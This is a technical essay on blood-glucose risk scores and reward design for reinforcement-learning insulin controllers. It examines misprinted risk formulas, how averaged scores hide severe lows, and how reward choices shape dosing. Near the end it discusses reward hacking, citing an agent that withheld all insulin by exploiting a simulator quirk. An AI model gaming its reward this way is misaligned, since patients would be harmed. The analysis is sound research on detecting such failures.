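A plain logarithm, with $\alpha = 1$, almost works: the two sums are 9.39 and 9.44. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.084 brings both to 10.761, and $\beta$ is half of that, 5.381. The last constant, $\gamma$, only sets the units. Kovatchev and colleagues choose 1.509 so that the ends of the meter's range land on $-\sqrt{10}$ and $+\sqrt{10}$. Squaring and multiplying by ten then gives a risk that runs from 0 to 100:

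$$f(g) = 1.509\left[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right], \qquad r(g) = 10\,f(g)^2$$

The Kovatchev risk is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and reaches 100 at 20 and 600 mg/dL. Distances between glucose levels seem more sensible on this scale than in mg/dL. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) gives the example of a rise from 180 to 250 mg/dL and a fall from 70 to 50. The rise is more than three times as large as the fall in mg/dL, but each adds 14.7 points of Kovatchev risk.

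These constants follow from the meter's two limits and the two ends of a target range from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large study of intensive insulin treatment. No data on harm went into them. Kovatchev and colleagues tested the transformed scale on a month of readings from each of 96 adults. A bell curve fit the transformed readings acceptably for 91 of them, and for 70 of the 96 the transformed readings were closer to a bell curve than the raw ones. This supports the claim that the new scale is statistically balanced. The formula also assumes that an hour at 180 harms a patient as much as an hour at 70, which the test doesn't show.

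Different conventions give different constants. *Model Predictive Control of glucose concentration in subjects with type 1 diabetes*, a 2008 conference paper by Magni, Raimondo and colleagues, uses a target range of 90 to 180 mg/dL and constants that put zero risk near 126 mg/dL. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management* recalculates the constants for a sensor that reads from 40 to 500 mg/dL and a target range of 70 to 140 mg/dL, which puts zero risk near 96 mg/dL. Because the scale is nearly logarithmic, zero risk always falls close to the geometric mean of the two readings that the designer treats as equally bad, so choosing those readings largely determines the glucose level with zero risk. For 70 and 180 mg/dL, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{70 \times 180} \approx 112$ mg/dL.

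The score is zero at 112.5 mg/dL, which Kovatchev describes as a zero-risk value for people with diabetes. This is higher than a healthy fasting value, which Kovatchev notes is below 100 mg/dL.

The constants above are for mg/dL, and readings in mmol/L need a different set (1.794, 1.026 and 1.861). Mixing them up is easy to spot, because an ordinary reading then gets a risk in the hundreds. The 0-to-100 range holds only between 20 and 600 mg/dL, and a badly trained agent can take a virtual patient outside it. At 5 mg/dL, the threshold for catastrophic failure, the Kovatchev risk is about 313. Below 1 mg/dL, the logarithm is negative and the formula does not give a real number. A score that uses sensor readings can instead understate the risk. The readings in Fox and colleagues' experiment go no lower than 40 mg/dL, where the risk is 36, so a patient whose true glucose is 20 would get about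 a third of the correct risk.

### The low and high blood glucose indices

A single average of $r(g)$ doesn't show whether the trouble came from lows or highs. Kovatchev and colleagues therefore split the risk curve at its zero and average each half separately:

$$\text{LBGI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_l(g_i), \qquad \text{HBGI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_h(g_i)$$

The low-side risk $r_l(g)$ equals $r(g)$ when $f(g)$ is negative and zero otherwise, and the high-side risk $r_h(g)$ equals $r(g)$ when $f(g)$ is positive and zero otherwise. The low blood glucose index (LBGI) and high blood glucose index (HBGI) are the averages of $r_l$ and $r_h$ over all readings, so they add up to the average risk. For readings of 50, 112.5, 180 and 250, only the first contributes to the LBGI. Its risk is 22.5, so the LBGI is 22.5 divided by 4, or 5.6. The last two readings give an HBGI of 7.5.

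Kovatchev and colleagues put patients with an LBGI below 2.5 in the lowest of three risk groups and those with an LBGI above 5 in the highest. For the HBGI, the cut-offs are 4.5 and 9. Because the split is at 112.5 mg/dL, a patient who stays at 90 mg/dL all day has an LBGI of 1.7, even though 90 is a normal reading.

### The Magni risk and its misprints

Magni, Raimondo and colleagues (2007), in *Model Predictive Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a controller on 100 virtual patients built from the model behind the UVA/Padova simulator. They kept Kovatchev's formula but changed the constants "to better suit control performance results". Later papers call the result the Magni risk, and usually print it with these constants:

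$$r_M(g) = 10\left[3.35506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

Magni and colleagues require the constants to make the risk 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and the same at 50 as at 400. The formula as usually printed, with a multiplier of 3.35506, gives 22.3 at 70 and 280 instead. Solving the conditions directly gives the same exponent and the same 3.7932, but a multiplier of 3.5506, so the usual figure looks like a typing error with an extra 3 after the decimal point. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, print 3.5506. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* and Tang (2025), in *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning*, print 3.35506.

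The extra digit lowers every value by 11%, so the ratios between values don't change. If the Magni risk is the entire score, the ranking of policies doesn't change either. The error matters when someone compares averages from different papers or adds a fixed term to the reward, such as a penalty for a failed run.

A second misprint would be much worse if anyone ran it. Fox and colleagues' paper has the multiplier inside the subtraction:

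$$10\left[3.35506\,(\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right]^2$$

The paper says that this formula equals 25 at 70 and 280 mg/dL, but as printed it gives about 553 and 1,087, and its minimum is near 3 mg/dL. An agent trained on it would earn the most reward by taking the patient's glucose below the threshold for catastrophic failure. Fox and colleagues' trained agents instead cut time in hypoglycaemia sharply compared with ordinary controllers, so their code almost certainly places the brackets correctly. *Robust Best-arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2023) repeats the printed formula, and *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also misplaces the bracket in the Kovatchev formula, which moves the minimum to about 25 mg/dL.

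A quick check of four values can catch all of these errors when a risk formula is copied into code. The Magni risk should be 25 at 70 and 280 mg/dL, and the Kovatchev risk should be 100 at 20 and 600 mg/dL.

### What glucose level each risk favours

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk, multiplier 3.35506 | Magni risk, multiplier 3.5506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
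| 112.5 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 17.6 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 |

The Kovatchev risk penalizes an hour at 50 mg/dL as much as an hour at 250. The Magni risk penalizes it as much as three hours at 250 or sixteen hours at 180. They differ because Kovatchev and colleagues assigned equal risk to 70 and 180, while Magni and colleagues assigned equal risk to 70 and 280. The Magni pairing lowers the penalty for high glucose and raises the zero-risk level to 139.

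An agent that could hold glucose perfectly steady would therefore settle at 112.5 mg/dL under the Kovatchev score and at 139 under the Magni score. Real meals make glucose swing, and both curves are steeper on the low side, so average risk is lowest when average glucose is above the zero-risk level. For example, if glucose spends half its time 50 mg/dL above a central value and half 50 below it, the average Kovatchev risk is lowest when that value is about 138, and the average Magni risk is lowest when it is about 160.

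Emerson and colleagues' results fit this. They ran a PID controller on three virtual patients for ten days at a time. Its total Magni risk was 18,100 with a target of 160 mg/dL, compared with 23,320 at 140 and 25,220 at 180. Their reinforcement-learning agent, which had smaller totals at most targets, did slightly better at 140 than at 160. The best target under a given score thus depends on how well the agent can control glucose swings.

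(The 2007 paper doesn't seem to have used its own score to choose a target. Its controller aimed for 112 mg/dL, where the Magni risk is above zero.)

The Magni risk also reaches zero near the average basal glucose of the virtual patients in the 2008 simulator, which is about 140 mg/dL. Between meals, an agent can therefore score close to the best possible just by giving the average patient the correct basal rate. Under the Kovatchev risk, it would have to lower glucose by nearly 30 mg/dL to score as well.

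I would not call either formula the correct one.

Choosing between them requires deciding how much high glucose to accept in order to avoid an hour of low glucose. That is a judgement about medicine and values, and it can't be settled by calibrating the curve.

### Time in range and the Glycemia Risk Index

Clinicians more often use time in range, the percentage of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

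$$\text{TIR} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[70 \le g_i \le 180]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Time in range is easy to explain to a patient, and it scores all readings within the range equally, so 75 counts the same as 139. But it ignores how far outside the range a reading lies, and on which side, as *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* notes. A reading of 30 therefore scores the same as one of 181.

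*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* illustrates the danger of relying on time in range alone. For virtual adults, a standard clinical dosing rule and a reinforcement-learning agent have almost the same time in range (69.8% and 69.1%), but glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL about eight times as often with the agent (2.79% versus 0.35%). According to a note under the table, the data were "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics", so the numbers are better as an illustration than as evidence about either controller.

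The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) keeps the simplicity of time in range but separates lows from highs and mild readings from extreme ones. Dugas, in *Data Overload in Diabetes Care*, describes it as a summary score that the physician David Klonoff helped create to simplify sensor data for patients and doctors. Its formula is

$$\text{GRI} = \min\left(100,\; 3.0\,P_{<54} + 2.4\,P_{54\text{–}69} + 1.6\,P_{>250} + 0.8\,P_{181\text{–}250}\right)$$

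where each $P$ is the percentage of readings in that band. The weights come from clinicians' ratings of sensor traces. A patient who spends 2% of the time below 54, 3% between 54 and 69, 5% above 250 and 20% between 181 and 250 has a GRI of 37.2, even though time in range is a respectable 70%.

The GRI is awkward for judging agents that fail badly. It gives all readings below 54 the same weight, so a reading of 20 counts no more than a reading of 50. It is also capped at 100, so a patient who is below 54 for a third of the day scores about the same as one who is there all day. An experimenter can fix the second problem by removing the cap and reporting the plain sum.

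### How an average hides a severe low

All of these scores average over time, so a brief but dangerous episode may barely affect them if the other hours are good. In a simplified, hypothetical example, glucose on day A is 200 mg/dL for six hours and 120 for the rest. On day B, it is 120 all day except for half an hour at 30.

| | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 140 | 118 |
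| Time in range | 75% | 98% |
| GRI | 20 | 6 |
| LBGI | 0 | 1.2 |
| HBGI | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Average Kovatchev risk | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Average Magni risk (multiplier 3.5506) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Lowest glucose (mg/dL) | 120 | 30 |

Day A shows mediocre control. Day B includes a low that could leave the patient unconscious, yet it has the better time in range, the better GRI and less than half the average Kovatchev risk. Its LBGI of 1.2 is in the lowest risk group and below the 1.7 of the patient who stays at a harmless 90. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* notes that a high LBGI may come from many mild lows or a few serious ones. Day B shows that the LBGI can also be small when there is a serious low.

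Among the scores that cover both highs and lows, only the Magni risk ranks the two days correctly, and a small change reverses its ranking. If day A has twelve hours at 200 instead of six, its average Magni risk rises to 4.0 and day B again scores better. Longer tests dilute the low further. In a ten-day run at 120 mg/dL, half an hour at 30 raises the average Magni risk from 1.1 to 1.4. Slightly higher glucose after dinner on a few of those days could raise it as much.

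A steeper penalty for lows only changes how short a low must be for the average to hide it. The remedy is to report a measure that isn't averaged over time, such as the lowest glucose in each run or the share of runs that end in catastrophic failure. Magni and colleagues plotted each virtual patient's lowest glucose against the highest, alongside their risk indices. On such a plot, day B would stand out because its lowest glucose is 30.

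## Turning the score into a reward for each step

A clinical score covers a whole run, but a reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward after every dose. Designers usually set that reward by rating how good each moment is, which often goes wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experienced practitioners to train an agent for a small grid game. The goal was to keep the agent fed for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. More than half of the practitioners (53%) wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. They had typically rated each situation on its own, but the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. For example, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns as much as "fed", the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

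Insulin rewards follow four main designs, which many papers combine. In the table, $\rho_t$ is the risk at step $t$ under either formula from the previous section, $a_t$ is the dose and $c$ is a weight.

| Design | Reward at step $t$ | What an agent learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative risk | $-\rho_t$ | To keep total risk low, or to end the run early if it can |
| Change in risk | $\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t$ | To finish safer than it started, with a weight on the time between that depends on discounting |
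| Bands | Fixed points for each glucose range | To stay inside the band, with little regard for how far outside it strays |
| Dose penalty | Any of these, minus $c\,a_t^2$ | To give smaller doses and spread them out |

### Negative risk

The simplest reward at each step is the negative of the risk. Over a run, these rewards add up to the negative of the average risk times the number of steps. If every run has the same length and rewards aren't discounted, the agent therefore trains on the score itself.

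The difficulty comes when a run can end early. Risk is never negative, so every further step costs the agent something, and an agent whose patient is in trouble can come out ahead by ending the run. Some designers add a large penalty for that. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, avoid such penalties because they found that a wide range of reward values works poorly. Their reward in simglucose lies between 0 and 1:

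$$r = \left(1-\frac{\rho}{180}\right)^2, \qquad R = \begin{cases} r & 70 \le g \le 180\\ 0.5\,r & 50 \le g < 70 \text{ or } g > 180\\ 0 & g < 50\end{cases}$$

Here $\rho$ is the Kovatchev risk and $g$ is glucose. The reward for each step is now zero or positive, so ending the run early never increases the total. The halving at the edges affects the reward much more than the risk formula does. The reward is 1 at 112.5 mg/dL and still 0.92 at 180, then drops to 0.46 at 181. Below 50 it is zero, so raising glucose from 25 to 45 does not increase the reward.

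Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the 30 virtual patients. The median time in range was 87.5%, with 0.75% of the time in hypoglycaemia, against 76.5% and 2.9% for a PID controller that received meal information. This improvement is hard to attribute to the reward, because a separate safety module rescales every dose, reduces insulin at night and stops it when glucose is below 80. The published ablation also varies the training tricks but not the reward.

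### Change in risk, the simglucose default

The simglucose default, $\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t$, looks sensible. Bringing a high reading down earns points at once, and letting glucose drift out of range loses them.

Now add the rewards over a run of $T$ steps. Each intermediate risk appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t) = \rho_0-\rho_T$$

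Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last risks. A patient can spend the whole night at 45 mg/dL without reducing the total, as long as glucose is back to normal when the run ends.

Discounting changes this. Write $d$ for the discount factor, to keep it apart from the $\gamma$ in the Kovatchev formula. The risk at step $t$ enters with weight $-d^{t-1}$ when it arrives and $+d^{t}$ one step later, which leaves $-(1-d)\,d^{t-1}$:

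$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d^{\,t-1}(\rho_{t-1}-\rho_t) = \rho_0-(1-d)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} d^{\,t-1}\rho_t - d^{\,T-1}\rho_T$$

The excursion counts again, at a small fraction of its size. Suppose glucose falls from 112.5 to 50 and recovers in four steps. (Real glucose doesn't move that fast, but the undiscounted sum would be the same if each stage lasted hours.)

| Step | Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Negative risk | Change in risk |
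|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112.5 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 70 | 7.8 | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 22.5 | −22.5 | −14.7 |
| 3 | 70 | 7.8 | −7.8 | +14.7 |
| 4 | 112.5 | 0 | 0 | +7.8 |
| Sum, no discounting | | | −38.1 | 0 |
| Sum, $d = 0.99$ | | | −37.7 | −0.38 |

The discounted penalty is exactly a hundredth of the penalty under negative risk. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so this factor alone does no harm. In a run that never ends, the last term vanishes, and rewarding the change in risk gives the same discounted total as negative risk, scaled down by that factor, plus a constant that the agent can't influence.

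In a short run, however, the last term can dominate. Suppose two controllers each treat a patient who starts at 180 mg/dL. One lowers glucose gently to 160, 145, 135 and 130. The other overshoots, with readings of 112.5, 50, 70 and 112.5. With $d = 0.99$, rewarding the change in risk gives the gentle controller 6.9 points and the overshooting one 7.4, so the agent learns to overshoot. Rewarding negative risk instead gives them −8.4 and −29.9, which favors the gentle controller.

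The size of this effect depends on the discount factor and the length of the run. The weights on all the later risks add up to one, and the final reading's share is $d^{T-1}$. With $d = 0.99$, that share is 37% in a run of 100 steps, the length of Xie's first example, and under 1% in a run of 480 steps, which is one day at three minutes per step. With $d = 0.999$, which Zhao and colleagues and Emerson and colleagues use with other rewards, the final reading's share would be 62% in a 480-step day. These shares assume that the algorithm treats the last step as a real end. When a run reaches a time limit, some algorithms, including that of Zhao and colleagues, add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. The final term then disappears, but it remains when a run ends because the treatment failed.

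The same algebra shows how to give quick feedback safely. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add certain bonuses to any reward without changing the best policy. Booth and colleagues contrast these with the usual improvised bonuses. For risk, the bonus is $\rho_{t-1}-d\,\rho_t$, with the risk counted as zero once a run has ended. The simglucose default equals this bonus minus $(1-d)\,\rho_t$, so only that small second term affects which policy is best. A designer who tried to correct the default by inserting the missing $d$ would be left with only the bonus, under which every policy is equally good. Adding the bonus to full negative risk gives quick feedback and keeps the right goal.

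### Bands around a target

Band rewards are easy to write and explain, but their point values can be misread. An example in Xie's documentation gives +1 in range, −1 above 180 mg/dL and −2 below 70, which seems to penalize a low twice as much as a high. In a run of fixed length, though, an agent that leaves the range also loses the +1, so a low is 3 points worse than staying in range and a high is 2 points worse. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) avoids this problem by giving zero in range, so its penalties of 3 below 70, 2 above 250 and 1 between 180 and 250 can be compared directly.

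That reward also estimates the time in each band from ten evenly spaced points between one glucose reading and the next, and readings are eight hours apart at night. This misses nothing in the paper's own simulator, which jumps straight from one reading to the next and has no glucose curve in between. In simglucose, a patient at 120 at bedtime and 110 in the morning would get a perfect score for the night even after three hours at 45.

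An abrupt jump in the penalty can also outweigh the rest of the reward. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* subtracts the squared relative distance from 120 mg/dL while glucose is between 80 and 180, and a flat 10 outside that range. The penalty therefore rises from 0.25 at 180 to 10 at 181, and is still 10 at 400 or 30. A reading of 79, which isn't hypoglycaemia, gets the same penalty as one that could kill. Once glucose is outside the range, the agent has an incentive to bring it back quickly but none to limit how far it strays, which favours large insulin corrections. The paper also caps the infusion rate to prevent lows from overdosing, so preventing them depends less on the reward.

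### Training one agent on different rewards

At the University of Tromsø, Tejedor Hernandez trained one kind of agent on eight rewards because designing rewards by hand is prone to error (*Evaluating Reward Functions for Blood Glucose Control Using Reinforcement Learning*). *Controlling Blood Glucose For Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* reports full results for the same kind of experiment with nine rewards. It uses one virtual patient in the Hovorka simulator, whose equations differ from those of the UVA/Padova model. A formula sets the meal boluses, with errors of up to 30% in the carbohydrate count, and the agent controls the rest of the insulin. Each trained agent was then tested on the same 100 randomly generated 36-hour scenarios, with four meals a day.

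Five of the rewards treat highs and lows alike. The binary reward gives 1 point between 72 and 180 mg/dL, and a tight version gives 1 point within 10 of the 108 target. The others use a bell curve around the target, the absolute distance from it, or the squared distance. (As printed, the absolute reward lacks a minus sign and would pay the agent for missing the target. The results show that the code has it right.)

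Two rewards, which the paper calls T1D and tight T1D, penalise lows much more heavily. T1D rises from 0 at 72 mg/dL to 1 at 108, then returns to 0 at 180. It falls steeply below 72 and stays at −100 below 54, so one step there cancels the reward from a hundred steps at 108. Above 180 it stays at 0, so severe hyperglycaemia at 400 gets the same reward as a mild high at 190. The tight version starts its penalties at 90 instead of 72.

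The last two are the negative Kovatchev risk and a reward that the paper names after Hovorka. The Hovorka reward measures the squared distance of glucose from a planned path back to the target, rather than from the target. The path falls linearly from a high and rises exponentially from a low, so the agent doesn't gain by rushing a correction.

The experiment ran twice, first with one unit of insulin for every 30 grams of carbohydrate, then with a more aggressive one unit for every 25. The table gives the percentage of time below 72 and above 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the sum of the LBGI and HBGI, and lower is better.

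| Reward | Low, 30 g | High, 30 g | Risk index, 30 g | Low, 25 g | High, 25 g | Risk index, 25 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent (basal-bolus) | 2.4 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Binary | 6.7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Bell curve | 6.2 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Absolute distance | 4.5 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Squared distance | 4.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
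| Negative Kovatchev risk | 3.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Tight binary | 0.6 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| T1D | 0.5 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| Tight T1D | 0.0 | 16.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| Hovorka | 0.0 | 11.1 | 4.6 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 4.1 |

Rewards that led to fewer lows generally led to more highs. Moving from the binary reward to tight T1D removed the lows, which had taken up 6.7% of the time, but raised time in hyperglycaemia from 6.4% to 16.4%. The Hovorka reward gave the best trade-off, since it also removed the lows but with about five percentage points less time in hyperglycaemia than tight T1D. An experimenter who looked only at time in range would choose squared distance, which had the highest time in range in both runs (89.8% and 92.8%) but left the patient low for 4.1% and 2.5% of the time.

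The paper counts the Kovatchev risk among the rewards that punish lows harder, and seems to present its poor results as unexpected. In the first run, the agent trained on it produced more lows than ordinary basal-bolus treatment. But the Kovatchev formula, unlike the T1D rewards, treats 70 and 180 mg/dL as equally bad, so the extra lows are less surprising than the agent's failure to achieve the lowest Kovatchev risk. Agents trained on the Hovorka reward and both T1D rewards achieved lower Kovatchev risk in both runs. Evidently, the right goal can be a poor training signal for a particular algorithm with limited training (here 100 rounds).

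Booth and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. They ranked thousands of rewards for their grid game by how well the trained agents did, and rankings from different discount factors, learning rates or algorithms were largely uncorrelated. The Tromsø results are for one patient and one algorithm, and the reported spread covers test days, not repeated training, so small gaps in the table could be luck. The difference in lows between the T1D or Hovorka rewards and the plain binary reward is much too large to be luck, and it appears in both runs.

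A newer comparison shows a similar trade-off. Dénes-Fazakas, Szilágyi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on each of four rewards in a third simulator, the Identifiable Virtual Patient model, and tested it on 13 meal patterns. The best reward, a smooth bump that is positive between 90 and 180 mg/dL and zero elsewhere, gave 68% time in range. A cosine curve came second. The smooth rewards did much better than the original step reward, which took values of −1, 1 and 0. The agents avoided lows "at the expense of significant hyperglycemia".

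The paper says that all four rewards peak near 120, but the printed formulas peak at 135 for the bump and 141 for the cosine, which would account for some of those highs. The bump is also flat at zero above 180, so an agent whose patient is at 300 gets no reward for a small improvement. A larger network that Dénes-Fazakas and colleagues later trained on the bump reached a median of 86% in range, but in some runs it gave no insulin while glucose kept climbing. The flat region may be why, although the paper doesn't test this.

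### Charging the agent for insulin

The "zone reward" in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) combines points for glucose ranges with a penalty for insulin. The agent earns 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL. It loses 1 point if glucose is below 100 and not rising, or above 150 and rising. If glucose leaves the range from 70 to 200, the agent loses 100 points and the run ends. The reward also subtracts $0.1\,a_t^2$ in every case, where the dose $a_t$ is a whole number of units from 0 to 5.

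They give two clinical reasons for the penalty: to avoid overdoses and to avoid insulin resistance, in which the body stops responding to small doses. The squared form fits the first reason better than the second, because it penalises insulin given all at once, not the total amount. If fractional doses were allowed, the 5.4-unit breakfast bolus from the earlier example would incur a penalty of 2.9 points in a single step, but only 0.5 if the agent gave 0.9 units in each of six steps. The patient would get the same amount of insulin, but on average 12.5 minutes later, so their glucose would peak higher after breakfast. A penalty on abrupt changes in dose, $(a_t-a_{t-1})^2$, would favour splitting the bolus even more strongly, because a single bolus is one large change up and another down. A designer who wants proper meal boluses would have to exempt them from the penalty.

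Basu and colleagues used this reward to train three kinds of agent on one virtual adult, adult#009. An agent that saw only the current glucose settled on one unit at every step. The researchers suggest it was avoiding both the penalty for large doses and the lows that followed them. A second agent also tracked how much earlier insulin was still active. It gave single units and stopped when appropriate, and none of its ten test runs ended in hypoglycaemia. A third, with a memory of past doses, gave doses from 0 to 5 units and often overdosed after meals, so the penalty alone didn't prevent overdosing. The largest possible penalty is 2.5 points, a quarter of the reward for one step in the target zone.

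Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reused the reward and the simulated patient with a better learning method. Their agent spent 85.6% of the test time in range, but almost every run ended when a meal pushed glucose above 200. It too mostly gave the smallest dose. Wang and Gu blame the small maximum dose and the shortage of large meals in training, and also mention the reward's penalty for insulin. Nobody seems to have trained the same agent without that penalty, which would show how much of the agent's caution comes from it.

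The weight on such a penalty is hard to justify. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* subtracts $0.001\,a_t^2$ from a band reward that peaks at 0.2, to discourage large overcorrections. An experimenter who trains an agent on either reward but scores it only on health risk is already using a proxy reward, because the score has no insulin term.

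### GUIDE and its bounded terms

*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that advises people who already use an automated pump. Once an hour it recommends a snack, an extra bolus or nothing. Its reward has six parts, for glucose, meals, insulin, sleep, stability and repetition.

The glucose part gives a reading of 125 mg/dL the maximum of 100 points, and the score falls linearly to zero at 70 and at 180. Beyond those limits, it subtracts 7 points for each mg/dL below 70 and 2 for each mg/dL above 180. Despite the steeper penalty for lows, readings of 50 and 250 each score −140 points, and the Kovatchev risk also weights these two readings equally.

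The other five parts are rules about behaviour, such as a penalty for eating again too soon after a meal. Each rule is multiplied by a coefficient and then clipped to a lower and an upper bound "to prevent reward exploitation and ensure numerical stability". Clipping stops the agent from getting an enormous reward by pushing one rule to an extreme value, but the agent can still collect a small reward repeatedly. If some rule rewards well-timed insulin, for instance, an agent that can also recommend food could raise glucose with a snack and then collect the reward for bringing it down. The penalty for repeated actions, with a coefficient of 1,000, discourages this loop, but whether it is enough depends on the bounds. The published parameters include the coefficients but not the bounds. Some insulin coefficients go up to 2,000, while an hour of perfect glucose adds 1,200, so the bounds also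 determine whether glucose dominates the reward, as Khamesian and colleagues intend.

GUIDE was tested in simulators fitted to records from 25 adults, on the assumption that everyone follows every recommendation. The best algorithm reached 85.5% time in range, with glucose low 0.5% of the time. Random recommendations reached 62%, which suggests that keeping glucose in range is fairly easy in these simulators. All the algorithms used the same reward, so the experiment did not test the effect of the clipping.

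### PAINT and rewards learned from patients

A designer can also avoid writing the reward at all. In PAINT, the system that Emerson and colleagues built, a patient looks at a record of past glucose and insulin and draws a line beneath it, high where things went as the patient wants and low where they didn't. A neural network learns to predict the line and then labels the rest of the record. The agent starts from a policy trained on the Magni risk, and PAINT adjusts it by maximising

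$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-\pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\big)^2$$

where $Q$ is the expected future reward under the learned labels, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the starting policy, and $\lambda$ is a slider that the patient can move. The second term holds the new doses close to the old ones.

No real patients took part. Hand-written functions produced the labels for three virtual patients, so the experiment can show what happens when labels express the goal poorly. For the goal of more time in range, one function rewarded glucose near 125 mg/dL and another rewarded insulin. Rewarding insulin raised time in range more, by 6.4 points compared with 3.8, but total Magni risk was also higher, at 24,180 compared with 17,560. An unrestricted agent with the insulin reward would give as much insulin as it could. Keeping the agent close to the safe policy, which comes from an ordinary risk formula, prevents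 this.

The test with wrong labels supports the same reading. Emerson and colleagues reversed the sign of some of the labels and found that performance held up with 80% of them reversed and deteriorated significantly only at 100%. If 80% of the labels in a given situation have the wrong sign, their average is −0.6 times the correct value. A network that minimises squared error learns roughly that average, so the learned reward should also have the wrong sign. If the agent still does well, something other than the learned reward is guiding it. Emerson and colleagues themselves suggest the cautious training method and the good behaviour in the data. They present the result as robustness, but it may also mean that correct labels have little effect on the agent.

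In one test, the labels rewarded insulin in the two hours before regular meals so that the agent would dose ahead. The agent instead gave more insulin after meals, probably because dosing before meals varied little in the records. Time in range after meals still rose from 33% to 44%, so the mismatch was harmless here.

Another set of labels could do real harm outside the experiment. Lying on a glucose sensor can produce a false low, which can lead a controller to cut insulin unnecessarily. To correct this, the labels rewarded insulin whenever the reading had changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes. A real rapid fall in glucose also meets that condition. A patient would know whether a low was real or caused by pressure on the sensor, but labeling a glucose trace doesn't give the controller a way to tell the two apart the next night.

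Learning the reward therefore moves most of the misspecification instead of removing it. The error can now be in the patient's labels, in the network's predictions for unlabelled situations, or in the formula behind the safe policy. The method does remove one kind of error, a designer's wrong assumption about what a particular patient wants. Even that gain is hard to measure in a simulator, because a virtual patient provides no way to tell whether a preference is reasonable. When the simulated patient's preferred average was near 200 mg/dL, PAINT achieved it, at a Magni risk of 34,190, almost twice the figure for a target of 140. This is a failure by the Magni score, but the higher target might be reasonable for someone who lives alone and no longer feels lows coming.

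## Checking that the agent is not exploiting the simulator

Before adding a proxy, an experimenter should train the agent on the true reward alone, because an agent can do harm for reasons that have nothing to do with a proxy. Fox and colleagues trained agents on health risk, with no charge for insulin, and for one of their 30 virtual patients, adolescent#002, the agents gave no insulin at all. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 97% of the time. If the reward had included the price of insulin, this would have looked like reward hacking, and the price would have got the blame. The real cause was a quirk of the simulation. Without insulin, this patient stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days, so the agents never incurred the large penalty for exceeding that level, and they stopped experimenting before they found anything better. (A real adolescent would probably develop ketoacidosis long before the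 ten days were up.)

Such a policy earns less true reward than any ordinary controller, so it would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking if the agent had trained on a plausible proxy. The definition doesn't distinguish harm caused by the proxy from harm caused by a simulator artefact. To separate the two, researchers can train the same agent on the true reward in the same simulator. If it does similar harm, the proxy isn't the cause.

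### The experiment and its results

Fox and colleagues wanted to build a controller that works without meal announcements, and they met the exploits along the way. Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, uses one neural network to choose doses and others to estimate the future reward of each choice. The dosing network learns to maximise

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t))\big]$$

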